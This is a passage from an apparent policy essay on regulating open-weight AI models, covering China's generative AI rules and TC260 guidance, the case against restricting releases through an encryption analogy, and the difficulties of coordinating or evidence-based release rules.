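China's 2023 rules on generative AI services cover both open and hosted models. Özcan and colleagues found that they deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with dangers particular to advanced models. Guidance from TC260, a national standards committee, addresses open models more directly. Tse and colleagues report that it recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on common rules, tell users about the risks and specify prohibited uses. The guidance has much the same weakness as a licence, since people who want to misuse a model can ignore a list of prohibited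 uses.

### The case against restricting releases

Critics argue that restrictions would greatly burden honest users without stopping determined misusers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares open weights to encryption software, which people can copy instantly, rather than to uranium centrifuges, which inspectors can find and count. It argues that closing access to open models would push their use into places that governments find harder to monitor. The paper instead recommends controls on computer chips and legal responsibility for companies that distribute open models commercially. Because governments could use chip controls for censorship, it also recommends independent audits and rules that expire unless renewed.

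The comparison with encryption holds for weights that are already public. It is less convincing for unreleased weights, because a few programmers can write encryption software, but only a small number of companies can afford to train a leading model, and governments know who most of them are. If all of these companies kept a particular kind of model private, someone who wanted to misuse one could not easily train their own.

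Getting all developers to agree to keep their weights private is difficult, particularly across borders. If American developers did so while Chinese developers published models of similar ability, people who misuse models would lose little. Researchers and small companies would also lose little, but they would depend more on foreign developers. The argument against restriction is therefore strongest when a comparable model is already available, and weakest for the first open model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon.

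Özcan and colleagues propose that developers release a powerful model openly only with credible evidence that they can manage its risks. Since current tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, a strict version of this rule would block the open release of every powerful model. To make the rule workable, governments would have to decide how much testing is enough and who should do it.
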